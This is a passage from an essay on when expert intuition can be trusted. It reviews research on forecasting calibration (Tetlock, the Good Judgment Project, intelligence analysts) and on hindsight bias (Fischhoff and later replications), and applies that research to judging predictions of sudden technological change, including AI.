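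A skilled intuition and a substitute of this kind feel the same to the person who has them. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt that he had come to know each candidate and could predict his performance. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet the feeling persisted with each new candidate. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. Hinton's "completely obvious" is much better evidence of how well his beliefs fitted together in 2016 than of whether they were true.

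### A regular environment and practice with feedback

In a regular environment, stable relationships connect the cues a person can observe with what happens next. Poker is regular even though its outcomes are uncertain, because good bets win more often over many hands. Picking individual shares is not, since any public information that predicted a share's future would already have moved its price. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with share-picking because outcomes in both are effectively unpredictable. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody can work out.

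Even in a regular environment, people need long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback to develop reliable intuition. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. Many did fall ill, because he spread the infection by not washing his hands between patients.

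The article's closest example to an unprecedented event is a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Fire and steel behave as regularly there as anywhere else, but even experienced firefighters' intuition is unreliable because none of them has had a chance to learn how such a building fails.

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared experts across occupations. He noticed that researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers who thought well of experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change. As Kahneman and Klein summarise his review, the experts who did well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, accountants, grain inspectors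 and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Good performance went with predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and things that do not change while the expert examines them.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as normal in a profession. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals and the people who consult them have difficulty seeing where the expertise ends. Newcomb was an astronomer, one of the occupations on Shanteau's list of good performers, but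 his work on orbits gave him no practice with wings and engines.

### What a specialist can know about a sudden break

A forecast of a sudden, unprecedented transition combines several judgements, some of which meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions far better than others. The physical laws that a technology must obey are highly regular, but when someone first makes it work also depends on money, rival projects, lucky discoveries and obstacles that nobody has met yet. Signs of an approaching transition may well exist, but people can learn which signs matter only by seeing several transitions and several false alarms.

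Long-range forecasters get very little practice with feedback. A meteorologist who forecasts the next day's rain can check 365 forecasts a year. Suppose that a scientist makes one twenty-year forecast every year from the age of 30. The first can be checked when the scientist is 50, and only sixteen can be checked by 65, all about overlapping periods. Sixteen forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, so the scientist would retire without finding out how good their forecasts were. If sudden technological changes are rare, there may be none in the periods these forecasts cover.

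The table shows roughly how well each part of such a forecast meets both conditions. The ratings would vary by technology.

| Judgement | Regular enough to learn? | Practice with feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proposed device breaks a physical law | Yes | Plenty, from calculation and experiment |
| What today's prototypes can do, and where they fail | Mostly | Plenty, often within days |
| Whether current methods will overcome a known obstacle | Partly | Some, from earlier projects |
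| In which decade an unprecedented break will come | Unknown | Almost none |
| How employers, customers and governments will respond | Weakly | Little, and slow to arrive |

A listener can therefore accept a specialist's account of how a technology works and how far it has progressed, while giving much less weight to the predicted date. Hinton had decades of practice with neural networks but none with predicting how many radiologists American hospitals would employ. The same distinction applies when a specialist says that something won't happen. An engineer can check whether a device would need a stronger material than any we have, but has no comparable experience to support the claim that it will not be built this century.

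Specialists can also notice when a case does not fit the patterns they know. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an anomaly as a mark of real expertise, and cite physicians who realise that a patient's symptoms match no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the cause. A researcher who is startled by a new result in their own field is using the same skill. Their surprise is some evidence that the old trend is no longer a good guide, but much weaker evidence of what will replace it.

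Statistical formulas are not a reliable substitute for expert intuition about an unprecedented transition. A formula needs many similar cases and a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete, and such a transition offers neither. Formulas do have a strong record against human judgement in other settings. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and human judges did better in only 8.

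In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Predictions made decades apart cannot all be right if each puts human-level AI about twenty years away. The study's best-known result was that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore gives no good evidence on whether AI experts knew more about the date than other people did. The clustering of dates is a separate finding, though it describes only published predictions that someone else collected.

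### Tetlock's twenty years of political forecasts

The largest early test of expert forecasting covered politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock published it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years and had collected more than 82,000 predictions when the study ended in 2003. Each prediction was a single probability, and experts gave three per question, so the number of questions was closer to 27,000.

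Each of Tetlock's questions offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For one question, the outcomes might be a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. For another, they might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. This design let Tetlock separate forecasts of continuity from forecasts of change in either direction. He scored the answers for both calibration and discrimination.

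According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts Tetlock studied barely beat random guessing, which gives all three outcomes the same chance. The more sophisticated statistical models he tested did far better than even the best human forecasters, according to Mandel and Barnes.

Accounts of the book differ on how the experts compared with other people. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, while Mandel and Barnes note that they outperformed undergraduates. The book often compared specialists with experts from other fields who answered the same questions, and the specialists did no better. Education and general knowledge of the world seem to have helped, but more years studying one country or economy did not.

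Specialisation did affect confidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, measures overconfidence as the gap between how sure people were and how often they were right. In Tetlock's study the gap averaged 12 percentage points. It was only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside the expert's own field. It was widest, at over 20 points, for long-term forecasts within that field, the type a specialist makes when asked about a distant transition in their own subject.

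How the experts reasoned affected their accuracy more than what they knew. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many things and combine them. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes used "but" and "although" freely and were often happy to answer "maybe". According to LeCompte, foxes consistently forecast better, and hedgehogs overpredicted change.

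That last result is a reason to distrust the feeling that radical change is obviously coming, at least when the feeling comes from a single grand theory. It doesn't show that people who expect continuity are generally right. The experts answered many ordinary questions about elections, growth and borders, and for most of them dramatic change was possible but unlikely. Someone who always predicted continuity would have scored respectably but missed every upheaval of the period.

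### Calibration in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little reason to improve, because nobody rewarded them for accuracy or showed them their errors promptly. A later tournament did both. From 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock. It recruited volunteers with university degrees, gave some about an hour of training in probability, and put some into online teams. Every forecaster saw Brier scores, which measure forecast error, as questions closed.

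Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and trained people working in teams by 0.7. Overconfidence was worst at the top of the scale. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and they were right in 84% of those.

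As in Tetlock's earlier work, expertise mattered little. Volunteers' ratings of their own knowledge of each question had no strong relationship with accuracy or calibration. The most accurate participants, whom the project called superforecasters, included lawyers, pharmacists, biochemists and a photographer. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes them as generalists, since the questions ranged too widely for anyone to be an expert in all of them. It is also unclear whether feedback made the volunteers so well calibrated, because they were good from the start, and those with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one.

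The best forecasters were slightly overconfident in one study and not noticeably so in another. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams for the second. These superforecasters were much better calibrated than trained forecasters in ordinary teams, but slightly overconfident at every level of confidence. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a technical paper from the company that grew out of the project, compared superforecasters with members of the public on 108 questions and found no noticeable overconfidence among the superforecasters. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public.

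*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), a statistical study of how to combine many people's forecasts, found that the combined forecasts were strongly underconfident before correction, though less so for groups with more expertise. This happens because people often hold different evidence. Suppose that two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then learns a separate fact that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts should be at about 84%. Averaging therefore makes the group forecast too cautious even if every member is perfectly calibrated. An average of expert opinion about a coming transition could be too cautious for the same reason. But if the experts all rely on the same evidence, pushing the average towards 0 or 100% would make it worse.

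### Intelligence analysts, on paper and in person

Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by fifteen intelligence analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit and found them accurate, although Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the experts who do badly. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

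The Canadian analysts were also underconfident. Moving each forecast about one step toward 0% or 100% on the unit's nine-point scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 scorable forecasts, again found that the analysts were well calibrated but underconfident. It did not find that easy topics explained their skill.

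Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts careful, since they had to defend each judgement to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts were most underconfident on difficult and important questions, where a mistake would matter most. Their written forecasts were also hardly raw intuition, because a manager reviewed each one, usually after consultation with colleagues and other officials.

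Experts' intuitive judgements can be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, who gave over 63,000 probability judgements. When they called a statement 90% likely to be true, it was true 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. They were about as overconfident as ordinary people who took the same survey online. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

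The contrast cannot prove that review and accountability caused the difference, because the Canadian study covered specialists writing about their own regions and excluded about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers for having ambiguous outcomes. It does show that the way an institution collects a judgement matters a great deal. A specialist's remark at a conference is much more like an answer to Friedman's survey than a reviewed intelligence report, so the specialist is probably overconfident.

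### What short-range questions leave out

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that questions in forecasting tournaments have clear-cut, well-defined terms that do not represent the messiness of real situations. IARPA chose questions that would generally resolve within a year, and the average question in Moore and colleagues' data stayed open for 114 days. IARPA also avoided events it judged less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered them too easy to forecast. These choices make sense for a test of skill, but they exclude most of the sudden and unprecedented changes that a long-range forecaster has to consider.

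A forecaster who is well calibrated between 10% and 90% may still be poorly calibrated near zero, and checking forecasts there takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent upheavals and none occurs. The probability of that result is 37% if the true chance of each was 1%, and still about 5% if it was 3%. A hundred resolved forecasts would thus leave some doubt about whether the forecaster was wrong by a factor of three, and no one has a hundred independent chances to forecast a transformation of the world economy.

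When members of the public in Karvetski's data gave outcomes almost no chance, 0.4% on average, those outcomes happened 6.5% of the time. Superforecasters did not show this pattern. This is some evidence for doubting most people when they call something "practically impossible", even an ordinary political event, and for trusting the best forecasters' low probabilities more. Long-range forecasts, such as those in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, can help show whether that trust should extend to events decades away.

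Even short-range questions are sometimes decided by an event nobody expected. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, close to the past frequency for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Although the trained teams had followed a sensible method, they scored 1.44 on Brier's original scale, where 2 is the worst possible, slightly worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals.

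In an essay from about ten years ago, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argued that his profession had repeatedly overestimated the forces of stability. Political scientists failed to foresee Donald Trump's nomination, Brexit, the turmoil under Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines and the threat that a populist government posed to Polish democracy. *The Party Decides*, a respected book on US presidential nominations, held that party elites effectively choose the candidates, but Trump won the Republican nomination with almost no support from them. Mounk has republished the essay with a new introduction that applies his argument to AI. He thinks social scientists are again uncritically using recent data to predict the future when the old patterns are breaking.

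Mounk says political scientists had become good at predicting how Supreme Court justices and members of Congress would vote, especially in stable periods. They had valid cues and plenty of feedback. But the condition that an environment must be regular has a weakness, because an environment can stop being regular, and people who learned their skill while it was regular may be slow to notice. Experience then makes them more confident in patterns that no longer hold.

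However, Mounk's list has the same selection effect as any collection of mistaken dismissals, so it is limited evidence of how often experts underrate change. He concedes that even a correct theory will miss some unlikely events. Studies that recorded forecasts in advance tend to suggest that experts overrate change instead. Tetlock's hedgehogs predicted too much change. Friedman's officials were especially prone to accept false claims, and Friedman thinks this habit may also lead people to overrate the chance that the status quo will change.

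These findings can all be true, because the researchers asked about specific changes, while Mounk's examples mostly surprised people who had not been considering them. People tend to give an outcome too high a probability when they concentrate on it alone, which is why the Good Judgment Project made forecasters assign a probability to every possible answer. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the chance of each upheaval on a list and underestimate the chance that something not on the list will happen.

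## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

A modern reader of Newcomb's 1901 essay can't easily imagine the uncertainty he faced. Psychologists have given the same evidence to people who know what happened and people who don't, to measure how much knowing the outcome changes their opinions.

### The Before and After groups

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported the founding experiments, which used events too obscure for participants to know the outcomes. One passage described a war that began in November 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on terrain that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, and British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. After reading the passage, students assigned probabilities totalling 100%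 to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the four After groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of these groups received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in light of the passage.

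The British won. The Before group gave that outcome an average probability of 33.8%, while students who had read that it happened gave it 57.2%. The table shows the same comparison for all four outcomes among the English-speaking students, with twenty in each group.

| Outcome | Before group | After group that read it had happened | Gain in points | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 | 2.6 |
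| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 | 2.6 |

The last column shows the odds after the report divided by the odds before it. A probability of 33.8% is odds of 0.51, and 57.2% is odds of 1.34, which is 2.6 times as high. The extra sentence therefore shifted the students' probability estimates as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 would have.

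Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its judged likelihood, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for the British victory, and the smallest increase was 3.6 points. The average likelihood ratio was 1.96, so reporting an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds. At that ratio, an outcome that would have seemed 20% likely seems about 33% likely once it is reported.

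Fischhoff called this tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism". Very few students thought the outcome had been completely inevitable, with only 2.1% of those who read an ending giving it a probability of 100%.

The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose after people were told it had happened. This pattern holds for odds but not for the gains in percentage points for the Gurkha war. Chance may also have exaggerated it, because the rise is calculated by dividing by the Before group's odds. If the twenty students in that group happened to guess low, the outcome would look both unlikely beforehand and strongly affected by the report.

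Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of each fact in the Gurkha passage on a seven-point scale. Students who did not know the ending rated the officers' hard-won caution 4.28, those who had read that the British won rated it 5.78, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. Similarly, someone who knows that aeroplanes succeeded may pick out the gliders of the 1890s as a clear sign, although in 1901 they were one fact among many.

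### Asking people to ignore the outcome

The first experiment did not show whether the students realised that the ending had influenced them. In the second, Fischhoff gave 80 students the passages with an ending attached and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than the Before groups had, only slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, when nobody had asked the students to ignore the ending.

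The Gurkha war was an exception. Students who were told that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, put the probability of a British victory at 29.8%, against 29.4% in the Hebrew-speaking Before group. Across all four outcomes, being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it by only about one percentage point on average. Fischhoff saw no reason for the weak result other than sampling error, but it shows how much an estimate of hindsight bias can depend on which story is used.

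The third experiment put participants in a position similar to that of someone reviewing an old forecast. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how likely each outcome had seemed to students elsewhere who did not know what had happened. For 14 of the 16 outcomes, guesses were higher among students who had read that the outcome happened than among those who had read no ending. The average difference was 8.7 points. Students who knew the outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to those who did not.

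### Remembered forecasts and scientific results

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as whether Nixon would meet Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

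The original forecasts were overconfident. Fischhoff noted in *Attribution Theory and Judgment under Uncertainty* that too many events judged very unlikely happened and too many judged very likely did not. But almost none of the events that the forecasters remembered giving low probabilities had happened. They had forgotten the errors that would have shown them their overconfidence, so an expert's memory of a good record is poor evidence that the record was good. The Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that intelligence analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

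*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) extended the research to science. Participants read the designs of several experiments, and some also learned a result. Those who knew the result thought it more likely to recur if someone ran the experiment again. Once people know a surprising finding, it can therefore look like one that scientists should have expected.

### Replications and average effects

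Two recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, got different results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found clear hindsight bias among 890 participants. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 participants and found the bias again. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not.

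Researchers usually express the size of such effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The last column of the next table converts d into the share of people who don't know the outcome who would give a lower estimate than the average person who does. If knowing the outcome made no difference, that share would be 50%. This conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

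| Research | Size | d | Uninformed people below the informed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, repeating Fischhoff | 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, repeating Slovic and Fischhoff | 608 people | 0.40 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues, all comparisons combined | 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |
| Meta-analysis from 1991 | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 64% |
| Meta-analysis from 2004 | 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |

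The Brazilian study may have been too small to rule out an effect of ordinary size. If its participants were spread evenly over five groups, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a d of 0.60 about 97% of the time, a d of 0.39 about 72% of the time and a d of 0.12 about 12% of the time. The combined figure of 0.12 is also uncertain. Seda and colleagues report a range of 0.07 to 0.37 around it, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint.

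Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12. The choice of passage could explain some of it, since the ending of the Gurkha war passage had little effect on Fischhoff's own students when they tried to ignore it. Translation or the participants' attention could also matter. Nationality is a weaker explanation, because researchers have found hindsight bias in many countries. FORRT's public database of replications lists a second failure to replicate Fischhoff, by Pinto in 2024. That study also examined depressive symptoms and may belong to the same project as the Brazilian one, so counting two failures against one success could be misleading.

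Meta-analyses have also found hindsight bias across many studies. *The hindsight bias*, a 1991 meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving it a higher probability, or a d of about 0.35 for groups of equal size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), found an average d of 0.39. The 1991 paper called the effect small and suggested that the bias was less worrying than people commonly assumed, but later writers often treat it as a serious problem. The two averages are nearly the same, so the disagreement is mostly about how much an effect of this size matters.

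Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a building, than for other material, so the overall averages may overstate the bias in judgements of real events. The 2004 average also leaves out effects whose size could not be recovered, which would make it too high if those effects tended to be small.

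### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In the review *Hindsight Bias*, Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs describe three parts of the bias. People may misremember what they predicted, come to see the outcome as inevitable, or believe that they personally foresaw it. Someone can show one of these without the others. For instance, they might think that a pandemic was bound to come one day but that they could never have predicted it.

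Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, tested all three during a real and sudden shock. From June to September 2020, people in Canada and the United States estimated future numbers of cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they learned the current numbers and tried to recall their estimates. The 175 people in the final analysis remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. Because of a programming error, everyone learned the outcome of every question, so there were no control questions. Some of the shift could therefore have come from people forgetting their estimates and making better-informed guesses.

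The same participants did not claim to have known all along that the pandemic would happen. On a scale from −3.5 (unforeseeable) to +3.5 (foreseeable), their average rating moved from −1.21 to −1.04 between the two sessions. Americans rated the pandemic as avoidable, while Canadians were close to neutral. The shift in a person's memory was not significantly related to the change in either rating. In a second experiment, people who knew the true numbers guessed how a peer would have answered two months earlier, and their guesses were again too close to those numbers.

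All the ratings came after the pandemic began, so they cannot show how much its arrival changed people's sense of what was foreseeable. But they show that people can misremember their forecasts of a sudden event while still saying that it was unforeseeable. An expert who says nobody could have foreseen a technological shock may also misremember what they predicted.

### How the bias arises

Several processes contribute to hindsight bias, and no single theory explains every finding. The simplest process involves memory. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. If they forget their guess, they may try to reconstruct it by starting from 324 and adjusting downwards. People usually stop adjusting too soon, so they might conclude that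 they had guessed 200.

Learning an answer also brings to mind other facts that fit it, which make the answer seem more natural. Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into what they already know so easily that they don't notice the change. Later experiments suggest that absorbing it takes some effort. In one, people showed hindsight bias while holding a two-digit number in mind but not while holding an eight-digit one. The longer number may have prevented them from absorbing the outcome, but it may also have affected how they tried to recall their answers, because they were holding it in mind during both steps.

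For historical events, explanation probably matters more than simple memory. Once people know the outcome, they look for causes, and a neat causal explanation makes the outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes as arguing that people accept one cause could lead to many different futures, but when they look back, they trace the outcome to its causes and neglect what else those causes could have produced. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turns that someone starting from the entrance might have taken.

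Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations of an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten. Thinking of ten explanations is difficult, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had not been so predictable. When the experimenters encouraged them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared.

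People's motives can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. Workers who were laid off rated the lay-offs as less foreseeable than colleagues who kept their jobs did, perhaps because admitting they saw the danger would have meant accepting some blame. But after Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Roese and Vohs suggest that people play down what they could have foreseen when they had some control over the result, and exaggerate it when they were bystanders. If that holds for technology, executives of a firm ruined by an invention will tend to call the outcome unforeseeable, while commentators will tend to call it obvious.

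### When surprise shrinks or reverses the bias

A very surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Calvillo and Gomes in which people watched traffic animations and stopped them as soon as they were certain that a crash was coming. Other participants saw how each animation ended and then, on a second viewing, judged when someone who didn't know the ending would stop it. For moderately surprising crashes, they placed that moment too early, which is hindsight bias. They showed no bias for unsurprising crashes. For highly surprising crashes, the bias reversed and they placed the moment too late.

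The psychologist Mark Pezzo explains such results by distinguishing the surprise people feel when they first learn an outcome from the surprise that remains after they have tried to make sense of it.

| Reaction to the outcome | Explanation | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Little surprise at first | Hardly needed | Little or no hindsight bias |
| Surprise at first | People find a convincing one | Strong hindsight bias |
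| Surprise at first | People fail to find one | No bias, or the reverse |

An experiment by Yopchick and Kim supports this account. They described a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and asked participants how likely each side's victory would have looked to someone who did not know the winner. When participants learned that the Hutu had won and that Hutu troops were better disciplined, they overestimated how likely a Hutu victory would have looked. They showed no bias when the detail they learned was irrelevant, such as that the Hutu started the battle by marching west. When they learned that the Tutsi had won even though Hutu troops were better disciplined, they underestimated how likely a Tutsi victory would have looked.

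These results fit Fischhoff's finding that learning an outcome raised its judged probability most when the outcome was unlikely. People still gave his least likely outcome an average probability of 6.3% beforehand, and the Gurkha passage contained reasons to expect either side to win, so a student could easily explain any ending. The experiments on surprise suggest that the effect might weaken or reverse for an event that people had thought almost impossible and still could not explain.

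A sudden technological transition could therefore distort people's opinion of forecasters in two opposite ways. Soon after the event, when nobody has a good explanation, people may be too ready to excuse those who missed it. Once historians and journalists have supplied a convincing story, the event may look like something any competent person should have predicted. This sequence is an inference from Pezzo's account. The experiments lasted minutes or months, while people judge old predictions about technology after decades of explanation.

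### Bias and legitimate learning

It is often reasonable to raise an estimate after learning an outcome. Fischhoff gave the example of a judge who has seen four wars indistinguishable from the one in Fischhoff's passage. The Gurkhas won two of them, so the judge gives them a 50% chance of winning the next. If they win that one, they have won three out of five, and the judge should raise the estimate for this kind of war, to 60% by simple frequency or 57% by Laplace's rule. The judge may also learn something from the outcome about colonial wars in general, or about how much the climate mattered.

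Fischhoff accepted that the changes in his first experiment could, in principle, reflect learning of this kind. A unique event has no known frequency to compare people's answers with, so the evidence of bias comes mainly from his second and third experiments. In those, students had to say what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome, and nothing they learned about the Gurkhas could change the correct answer.

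A forecaster can learn a lot from a single outcome. Suppose a forecaster considers two theories about a field of technology equally plausible. A breakthrough in the next ten years has a 5% chance if the first theory is true and a 40% chance if the second is true, so the forecast is the average, 22.5%. The breakthrough then happens, which makes the second theory eight times as plausible as the first. If the same chances apply to the following decade, the forecaster should now put the chance of another breakthrough at about 36%.

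The forecaster may also say that the first breakthrough was probably more likely than it had seemed, since the second theory is now the more probable one. But the claim "I always thought it had a 36% chance" would be false. Criticising a rival who gave 22.5% on the same evidence would also be unfair, unless the outcome reveals that the rival misread something available at the time. Roese and Vohs make a similar distinction. A doctor should use a new X-ray that clearly shows a tumour to treat the patient, but the new X-ray does not prove that a colleague should have seen the tumour on an earlier, unclear one.

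Learning and hindsight bias may be hard to separate because the same mental process can produce both. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated numerical values for various objects and then learned the true values of different objects of the same kind. They became better at estimating the values of new objects, but their memories of their first estimates also shifted towards the truth.

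Forgetting what they used to believe can keep people from learning more. Forecasters who underestimate how often they were surprised have little reason to change their methods. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment on horse racing in which a procedure that encouraged hindsight bias made people more confident about later bets and more willing to place them. In another experiment, people watched a video of a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those told they had guessed correctly rated themselves as better judges of other people in general. A forecaster who was right about one sudden technological change could easily conclude that they are good at predicting such changes in general.

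### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias or telling them to ignore the outcome does little to prevent it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against it either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship.

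Roese and Vohs single out one consistently effective method, which is to have people explain how something else could have happened. In one experiment, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, although it did not disappear. The 2004 meta-analysis doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it combined all attempts to reduce the bias, including those likely to fail. But Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) conclude in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* that a sizeable reduction typically takes a great deal of effort.

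Asking people to imagine too many alternative outcomes can backfire, because those who struggle to think of a tenth may decide that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three. Imagining a change to a single cause can also backfire. "If she had trained harder, she would have won" offers a satisfying explanation of why she lost, and can make the loss seem more inevitable. Someone judging Newcomb would therefore do better to describe two or three ways powered flight could have taken another thirty years than to ask which one experiment would have changed his mind.

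Hindsight bias also disappears when people learn that the outcome they were given was wrong. This shows that people can sometimes undo the influence of an answer, but it doesn't help them judge predictions about things that really happened.

If a forecast and its probability are written down in advance, nobody has to remember them later, but reviewers may still think the probability should have been higher. The surest protection is to have the reasoning judged by people who do not know the outcome, like Fischhoff's Before groups. Such people are easy to find for an obscure war in Nepal but almost impossible to find for the invention of the aeroplane.

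## Judging inventions and old predictions after the fact

US patent law requires judges and juries to judge the past as if they did not know how it turned out. An inventor cannot patent something that would already have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, so they have to decide whether the invention would have seemed obvious just before it existed, even though they have since seen it and perhaps used it. Judging whether Newcomb should have expected the aeroplane is nearly the same task.

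### Mandel's patent experiments

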